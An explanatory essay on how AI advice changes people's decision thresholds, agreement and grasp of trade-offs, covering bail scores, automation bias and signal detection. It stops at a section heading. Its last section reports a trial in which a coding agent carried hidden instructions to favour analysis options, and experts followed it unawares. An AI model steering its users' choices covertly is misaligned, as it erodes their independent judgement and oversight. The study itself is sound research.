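# How AI Advice Affects Deliberation, Agreement and the Understanding of Trade-offs

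## How a machine's advice can settle a trade-off

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Judges use such systems when they set bail, doctors when they read scans and lenders when they approve loans, and general-purpose chatbots now offer similar help to anyone. Many of these decisions involve a trade-off, where getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another. For example, a doctor may miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms, and a judge may prevent more crimes by people awaiting trial but jail more harmless people. Advice can help people decide faster and reach agreement, but it may also leave them less aware of what they gave up.

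Bail is a useful example because both sides of the trade-off are clear. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug charges, a gun charge and two traffic violations. The judge could let him wait for his trial at home or require money for his release. She set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before the trial. McKay notes that bail is meant to protect the community and get defendants back to court, but that a person can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

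Suppose a system advises a judge to hold a defendant. The advice may change how long the judge takes to decide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that in Kentucky this was only a few minutes on the phone to begin with. The advice may also change agreement, meaning whether the judge reaches the same decision as the system or, if several people decide together, how far they reach consensus. Consensus means holding the same position, whatever each person's reasons. Finally, the advice may change the decision's accuracy and the judge's understanding, meaning whether the judge could say afterwards what the decision gave up.

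These four outcomes don't always improve together. A judge may decide faster because the system did some tedious reading or because she skipped deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against the options, and timing alone is not enough to tell which. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because a mistake is visible only when the judge was lenient. As McKay points out, nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have come back for trial. Understanding is probably the hardest of the four to measure, and good results on the other three are no substitute for it.

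The kind of output the judge gets also matters. From March 2011 to mid-2013 Kentucky used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. A pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one, with a maximum total of 24. Court officers then gave the judge the prediction, which was that the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation, an output that names the option to choose. It recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which meant a score below 14. Albright calculates that a threshold matching what judges were already doing would have been 4. The scores were the same under either threshold, so the ten-point difference was the legislature's choice about how much risk was worth accepting to keep people out of jail. Albright therefore describes a recommendation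 as a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions.

### Automation bias

Early research on people who rely too much on machines came from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people who fly with computers that warn and instruct them. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a judge jails someone on a miscalculated score. Following wrong advice is also called overreliance. An error of omission means missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a judge overlooks a threat in the file because the checklist has no question about threats.

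Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, following a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and the other instruments could not. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

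Yet the students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. People can therefore show automation bias and still be more accurate with an aid than without one. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found a closely related habit, monitoring a machine too little, in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

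Tasks like these have a right answer, because the gauge is either in the red zone or not. But the right bail decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, even with a perfect estimate of the risk.

### The cost of each error

A short calculation makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a crime. Jailing someone who would have done neither is a false positive, and its cost is C_FP. Releasing someone who does one of them is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Detention goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Release goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Detention is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

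*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, or how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. The rule appears in several fields. In machine learning, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits it to Elkan. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive it for a judge deciding whether to jail someone. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model in medicine is closely related. *The threshold model revisited* introduces that model by asking at what probability of disease a decision-maker would be indifferent between treating and not treating.

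A judge who thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release should detain a defendant only when the risk exceeds 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose she uses a tool that recommends detention whenever the risk exceeds 0.5, a threshold that is right only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. For most defendants the difference is harmless, since both thresholds lead to the same decision at a risk of 0.2 or 0.9. But at a risk of 0.6 the tool recommends detention, even though by the judge's own values release has half the expected harm (0.6 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for detention).

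If she follows the recommendation to detain, she has hardly shown automation bias in the usual sense. The estimate of 0.6 may be sound, and if the defendant goes on to miss court, nobody will call the advice wrong. But the advice has replaced her own weighing of the two errors, and she can't see this on the screen, because a recommendation to detain looks the same whether it rests on a ratio of three to one or one to one. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) makes the general point that a recommended action may not be enough for decisions that reflect what the person privately knows and prefers.

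Anyone who knows the cut-off can work out the trade-off it implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease, and is therefore acting as if an untreated case were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A cut-off of 0.5 is the most likely to go unnoticed, because it doesn't look like a choice. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of tests for resistant bacteria in wounds, adopts 0.50 as a "neutral" reference point, but notes that this gives a missed resistant infection the same weight as a false alarm. Few doctors would choose to weight those two errors equally.

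The rule is a simplification. It needs roughly accurate probabilities. It ignores the harm of jailing someone who would have offended, and counting that harm would raise the threshold. It also applies one threshold to everyone, although jail harms some people more than others. Three weeks in jail is worse for a single parent with a new job than for someone with neither, so in principle each case could have its own threshold.

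### Sensitivity and threshold

A change in someone's threshold is easy to miss in an experiment, because the most common measure, the percentage of correct answers, mixes it up with something else. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, pulls the two apart. It starts from two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of true cases to which a person says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-cases to which the person also says yes. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then

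sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity is how well a person tells true cases from false ones, regardless of any leaning towards yes or no. A sensitivity of zero means the person does no better than guessing. The criterion is the decision threshold on a different scale. Zero is neutral, a negative value means a leaning towards yes, and a positive value means a leaning towards no. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives juries as an example. The wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

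Imagine a radiologist who reads 200 scans, half of them with a tumour, first alone and then with a system's advice.

| | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Tumours missed, of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms, of 100 healthy scans | 20 | 34 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.43 |

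In this invented example, the radiologist has become no better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, and accuracy has barely changed. But misses have halved and false alarms have risen by 14 percentage points, so the radiologist is practising medicine differently. The pattern is realistic, since *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found similar accuracy but a lower decision threshold among people who received recommendations in a word-puzzle task.

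The change adds 14 false alarms and prevents ten misses, so it is an improvement only for someone who thinks a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a criterion of −0.43 at this level of sensitivity is exactly right for someone who thinks a miss is about twice as bad. The radiologist may agree with that ratio, but the advice moved her to it without anyone asking her.

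The even split between sick and healthy people also makes the trade-off look more favourable than it would in a screening programme, where disease is rare. Among 1,000 people of whom ten have a tumour, the same shift would find nine tumours instead of eight but raise the number of false alarms from 198 to about 337. Accuracy would fall from 80% to 66%, so a simple count of correct answers would at least reveal the change.

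As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d' is independent of a person's leaning only if the evidence for true cases and for non-cases follows bell curves of equal width, and researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers alone. In any study that reports these measures, a small difference in d' between two groups may therefore reflect a difference in threshold.

### Why the user may not notice

Researchers have proposed several ways that advice could replace a person's own weighing of the errors. The simplest is that checking takes effort. To apply her own threshold, a judge has to estimate the risk herself, which can seem unnecessary once she has an answer in front of her. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, links automation bias to people's general habit of saving mental effort. People are more likely to trust an output too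 much when it is harder to verify and when their workload is heavier. A reliable system adds to the problem, because people stop checking it after it has repeatedly been right.

Skipping the check can be sensible when the advice is right 94% of the time. But people would also have used the check to consider how serious each mistake would be, and a system's reliability is no reason to skip that thinking. I don't think effort fully explains why people skip the check.

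In Skitka's study, students with the aid rated the task just as difficult as students without it did, reported trying just as hard, and tracked the moving target no better.

A stated answer can also become an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little, or a default that they need a reason to leave. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a default, a mistake carries an extra penalty for the decision-maker if it went against the advice, because it may bring an audit or a public row, or simply because it feels worse. Suppose the judge from the earlier example faces a private penalty of 2 when she releases someone against advice and that person then offends. Her threshold for detention falls from 0.75 to 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. She still believes that a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, but she now decides as if the two errors were equally bad.

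Kentucky offers some evidence that this happens outside the model. Judges there could already see the risk levels before the law of June 2011, so the recommendation mostly told them nothing new about a defendant and should have changed little if advice worked only by informing people. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off. She attributes this to liability, because the legislature takes part of the blame when a release that follows the recommendation goes wrong. The data fit that account but do not rule out plain anchoring. The difference may matter for the judge's grasp of the trade-off, since a judge who follows the recommendation for cover knows what she is doing, while one who has anchored on it may not. Defaults can move a threshold in either direction, and the Kentucky advice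 pushed towards leniency.

In groups, people who all see the same recommendation may also stop sharing what only some of them know. Suppose three officials review a detention. One knows that the defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital, and another knows that he has just found work. Without advice, they would have to discuss the case to reach a decision, and both facts would probably come out. If a system has already recommended detention and each official privately finds that plausible, they can agree in a minute without mentioning either fact, having deliberated less than any one of them could have. McLaughlin and Spiess show a similar effect for individuals in their model, where people who defer to a recommendation reveal less of their private information through their choices. They also cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which too much adherence to AI advice made opinions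 less diverse and could make group decisions worse. The direct test is a hidden-profile experiment, which gives different facts to different group members.

### The case for a written formula

There is good reason to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that people without a machine know what they are trading away. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes clinicians as weighing harm against benefit intuitively, treating suspected malaria on fairly weak evidence but wanting near certainty before chemotherapy. These thresholds are unwritten, and estimating them takes a special method. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists, who were working without computers, classified the same X-ray differently. This puzzled the profession until researchers discovered that the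 radiologists were partly using different thresholds.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make a case for algorithms. They write that human decisions are often opaque even to the person who makes them, and that people may construct their reasons after the fact. With an algorithm, someone has to choose the objective, and an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see how the result changes. If unequal schooling meant that a college could admit more minority students only by accepting lower first-year grades, the algorithm would quantify the trade-off and the college would have to state which balance it preferred. Kosuke Imai, who has studied bail advice in a randomised trial, argues similarly in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that algorithms are much easier to understand and repair than people.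 His colleague James Greiner suggests that people who fear AI should perhaps fear unguided human decisions more.

Better prediction can also make the trade-off itself easier. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail cases which found that an algorithm could in principle reduce the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime. That is a large gain by anybody's values, but a city would still have a choice to make, because it could take some of the gain as less crime instead. Albright notes that ranking defendants by risk doesn't determine how many of them to jail. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of algorithms who describes an algorithm as "the opposite of a conversation," says in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* that this is a philosophical and political question that people need to talk about.

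O'Neil's remark is too strong for Kentucky, where the legislature set the cut-off and anyone could read it. Other places build the choice into a published procedure. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula combines risk scores with local tolerance for misconduct. The argument for formulas is therefore a good answer to the claim that machines are bound to hide trade-offs, but it is weaker as an account of what the user sees. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the benefits depend on rules about storing data and opening the system to inspection, and those rules mainly serve courts and auditors who examine it later. A Kentucky judge on the phone heard a risk level and a recommendation, and would have had to work out for herself the relative weight given to each kind of error.

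With a language model, there may be no ratio to publish. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave bail cases to the model Llama 3. They prompted it to release people if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and to require cash bail if the risks of missed court dates and new crimes were "too high", but they did not define "too high" in the prompt. Anyone who wanted to know the weights behind the answers would have to infer them from many answers, much as researchers do with doctors.

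## Laboratory experiments on recommendations, speed and errors

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA published the simulated-flight experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce and followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without it.

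The aid worked on 88 of the 100 events and failed on the other 12. On the 88, students with the aid responded correctly an average of 83.0 times and students without it 71.9 times. Subtracting these averages from the overall scores gives 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it on the 12 events where it failed. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. This is a net benefit if every mistake matters equally, but a net harm if a mistake on the 12 events is more than 1.8 times as serious as one on the other 88. That is possible in a real cockpit, where the events that a warning system misses may be the unusual ones.

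Students also differed widely. Only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), although some may have been making excuses for mistakes they had noticed. The experiment measured errors but not speed or understanding of trade-offs.

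### Faster answers and a lower threshold

Benk and Miller showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. The evidence was ambiguous, so people could reasonably be strict or lenient in judging it. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The advice came from the language model GPT-4, and the researchers calibrated the advice to be right 70% of the time.

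One group worked without AI, and a second saw a yes-or-no recommendation. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

People who saw only a recommendation were the fastest of the five groups, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. The groups differed significantly in criterion, but not in accuracy or sensitivity.

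| What people saw | Change in criterion, c, compared with no AI | Resulting c |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.16 |
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | 0.82 |
| Recommendation and exploring tool | −0.21 | 0.95 |
| Exploring tool only | −0.09 (not significant) | 1.07 |

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias" because a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown it. The unaided criterion of 1.16 was very strict, though the word "bias" suggests that it was the right one. If, for example, sensitivity was 1 and half the puzzles contained the theme, unaided people would have found only 25 of every 100 themes, with five false alarms per 100 puzzles that had no theme. At the lowest criterion in the table, 0.82, they would have found 37 themes, with nine false alarms.

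Anyone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should welcome that change. On the same assumptions, a criterion of 1.16 is right for someone who thinks a false alarm is about 3.2 times as bad as a miss, and 0.82 is right for someone who thinks it is about 2.3 times as bad. Benk and Miller introduce their study with an analyst searching digital files for suspects. A strict threshold is easy to defend in that case because a false alarm may mean accusing an innocent person, but a word puzzle gives people little reason to fear one error more than the other. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations moved the threshold, but it can't show whether the change was harmful, because that depends on consequences that errors in the task did not have.

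It is also unclear whether people judged their own evidence less strictly or sometimes copied the system. In the illustration, unaided people say yes to 15% of puzzles. If the system said yes to around half of them, anyone who sometimes copied it would say yes more often, and their measured criterion would fall even if they judged their own evidence as strictly as before. The people affected by the decisions would suffer the same errors either way, but the difference matters to a designer because reminding users of their own standards won't help much if they are copying.

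The lack of a statistically significant difference in accuracy does not show that there was no difference. Each phase had ten puzzles, and one person's hit rate may be based on about five of them, so the measurements are noisy and the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. The same caution applies to the group that explored evidence without a recommendation. Its threshold did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, but it was also only 0.10 away from that of people who saw a plain recommendation. Each estimate in the table has a standard error of 0.06, so a gap of that size could well be due to chance. The difference between the evidence-only group and the group that got a recommendation and an explanation is much clearer.

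Recommendations saved almost 20 seconds per puzzle with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the slower group may have benefited from the extra time, since its sensitivity improved the most between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

### How a risk score changed the weight of risk

People who see a risk score might detain fewer defendants because they now think defendants are less risky, or because they will now accept more risk. Only the second is a change in how they make the trade-off, and researchers can't distinguish the two if their experiment records only decisions.

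Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied how a risk score affects people's decisions separately from how it affects their estimates of risk. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. About half dealt with bail and the others with government loans for home improvements, where avoiding unpaid loans competes with helping people on low incomes. Some saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, with no recommendation about what to do, and others saw no score. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the rest estimated the risk.

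Some participants estimated risk and others made the decisions, because asking decision-makers to estimate risk would itself have made risk more prominent in their minds, which was the effect under study. Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant or applicant, separately for participants who saw the score and those who didn't, and used the averages as the risk that decision-makers perceived. They could then test whether seeing a score changed how people responded to the same perceived risk.

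For loans, the score made the estimates more accurate and reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen used a simulation to estimate that rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if people's attitude to risk had stayed the same. But people with the score were also more cautious, and with this change included, rejections came to 23.2%. People who perceived an applicant's risk as 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejecting the loan without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

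For bail, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, detention became 6.3 percentage points less likely, and at 60% it became 8.7 points more likely. In the simulation, this reduced detention overall and made decisions match defendants' later behaviour better. But detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and only 3.0 for Black defendants, so the racial gap in detention grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether someone cares more about the number of people in jail or about the gap.

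The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score paid more attention to risk in their decisions than those who had not, but afterwards they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. This experiment comes closer than any other in this section to measuring whether people understood the trade-off they had made. It suggests that people can change their position on a trade-off and sincerely describe one that doesn't match their decisions.

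One weakness of the method is that the perceived risk came from people other than the decision-makers. Those who estimated risk could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, so they had a reason to study the score, while decision-makers had no such bonus. If many decision-makers on loans barely looked at the score, they would have gone on rejecting about as many applicants as before, and the rejection rate did hardly change, from 22.1% to 23.1%. But because the analysis used the estimators' lower perceived risk, it would have made these decision-makers look more cautious than they were. Inattention to the score can't fully explain the results, because decisions on loans also became slightly less accurate and the detention rate on bail did change. Still, the loan result probably overstates the change in attitude if decision-makers relied on the score less than estimators did.

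Even with that doubt, the experiment is the most direct laboratory test of whether advice shifts a trade-off. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed decisions by judges who could already see the risk levels. In the experiment, the shift happened when volunteers saw only a score, with no recommendation. A score for one side of a trade-off can draw attention to that side, and the volunteers saw no matching score for the harm that jail would do to the defendant.

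### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people decline to answer when they lack the evidence. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it almost always did.

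In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined only 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%. When no money was at stake, people with access to the model answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

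Using questions that the model fails on made it possible to distinguish overreliance from good use. If the advice had been reliable, saying "I don't know" less often would have been sensible. With such questions, though, the accuracy figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were chosen because the model fails on them, and those who had found chatbots reliable about films had a fair reason to expect correct answers.

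Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Their payment scheme allows another explanation. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under those rules, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Participants with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. They may have had a reasonable threshold but misjudged the evidence. The reported rates imply an average loss of about 6.4 cents per question with AI and 1.3 cents without it.

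Paying people helped a little in the fourth experiment, which reminded them of the payments before every question. People with AI declined 8% of questions when money was at stake, compared with 2% when it was not. They also asked for advice less often and got 16% of answers right instead of 11%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this. In the fifth and last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like a summary above search results. Without money at stake, people declined only 1% of questions, compared with 35% when there was no advice, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

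PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a related experiment with 450 people, in which a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The increase suggests that many people can catch errors when they have a reason to look, although participants still accepted more than half of the faulty advice.

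An assistant that is wrong almost every time is also unusual, and real users are more likely to meet an error after a long run of good answers. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers or both. According to a later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. If that holds generally, a test of speed and accuracy during the first weeks of use could make direct answers look like the best design, because the harm appears only when the system fails. The essay doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to weigh against the time that direct answers save.

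### Whether training protects people

Training might protect soldiers, doctors and judges from some of the errors that paid volunteers make. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Across all trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

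The cadets clearly resisted wrong advice better, but their training in AI may not be the reason. They were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, which is little better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But the groups may have differed in other ways, since the public was surveyed in nine countries in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets also switched less often than the public when the advice came from a human analyst, so they may have been harder to sway in general. In their favour, they switched almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no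 distinction.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. With five easier trials per person and AI advice in 45% of them, 702 people would have received advice in about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The rejection rate therefore seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. If so, it is weak evidence of distrust of AI.

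A second experiment in Skitka's report is a better test of training, because it assigned training at random. It used the same flight task with 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those who also learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59. There was no reliable improvement from telling students that they must verify every instruction, displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission. That may be because a missed event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check and no signal that they should look.

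Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which professional pilots, who had far more training than any of these students, received a false engine-fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Ignorance of the trade-off does not easily explain their actions. The result suggests that people can understand a trade-off in general and still fail to apply that understanding when a warning comes.

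Benk and Miller go further and conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. In their data, people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. This doesn't quite test the claim, because it doesn't compare how far recommendations moved the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people. The participants were also volunteers with varying knowledge of word puzzles, which is very different from a forensic analyst's experience.

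### From volunteers to professionals

Most of these experiments gave or withheld advice at random, so they can show that the advice caused the change. They are less useful for predicting how many errors a real system would cause, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. Their choices ranged from 12 events in 100 in the flight task to nearly every answer in the film questions. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, but a hospital can't assume that its staff would follow wrong advice about scans at the same rate, because people's willingness to check depends partly on how often they have seen the system fail.

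Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A participant in the film experiments could lose at most 60 cents, and the cadets earned 0.1% of the points in a course. A judge who releases someone dangerous may face a public scandal, which could make her check the advice more carefully or follow it to protect herself from blame. Volunteers may also have no settled view about how bad a wrongful detention is. Someone who has played a judge for 19 minutes is probably easier to influence than someone who has set bail for ten years, so experiments like Green and Chen's may exaggerate how far a professional's threshold would shift.

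Green and Chen defend using volunteers by citing research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as other people. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a richer one, so professionals also respond to such scores. The experiment recorded only decisions, so it could not show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to it.

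Short tasks also don't show what happens later. In the word puzzles, people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, so their thresholds may still have been falling when the experiment ended. Feedback over months or years might correct this shift, and in many jobs it would, but a judge gets such feedback only on the people she released.

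## Experiments in which the AI does the analysis

In these experiments people got one answer or one score at a time, and they knew which decision it was about. Someone who delegates an analysis gets a result that depends on many decisions. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Suppose a city asks an agent whether a bail reform worked. The agent has to choose what counts as working, which defendants to compare, how many years to include and how to handle missing records. Many of these choices involve a trade-off. Adding older cases, for instance, makes the estimate steadier but less relevant to today's courts. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, and the city may see the result of only one.

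In early 2026, most researchers still did not delegate analysis to AI in this way. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as people usually assume. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, whose full paper is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave data about a fictional farming cooperative to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences. Working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the analysts had to estimate whether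 an advisory programme made farms more productive, and then recommend extending or ending it.

The analysis required four choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew none of this. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured.

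| Choice | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in level between farms, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members of the cooperative, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

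The choice of weighting can decide the outcome. In an invented example, nine small farms grow 10 tonnes each and one large farm grows 110. The programme raises yields by 6% on the small farms and does nothing for the large one. Counting every farm equally gives an average gain of 5.4%. Weighting by production gives 2.7%, because the large farm grows more than half the crop. Obozrevatel reports that the analysts had a threshold of 3 to 4% for the improvement in productivity, so the weighting would determine whether this programme survives. Equal weights suit a cooperative that cares about its typical member, while one that cares about the total harvest would weight by production.

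Across the four choices, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. They would have matched a coin flip about half the time, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the effect as a difference of 72 percentage points. On average, about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a side before it argued for one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, these analysts switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent opposed their view and in 6% when it agreed.

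The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, for which another coin flip decided its position. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the opposite. With about 25 people on each side, the difference is four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the overall effect on recommendations was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not after adjustment for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

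By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the threshold, which left less room for persuasion. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The difference is about ten people at most, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that much of the agent's influence on the outcome came through the analysis. Analysts who carefully check an estimate against a threshold may therefore be applying their judgement after most of the decision has been made.

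### What the analysts noticed

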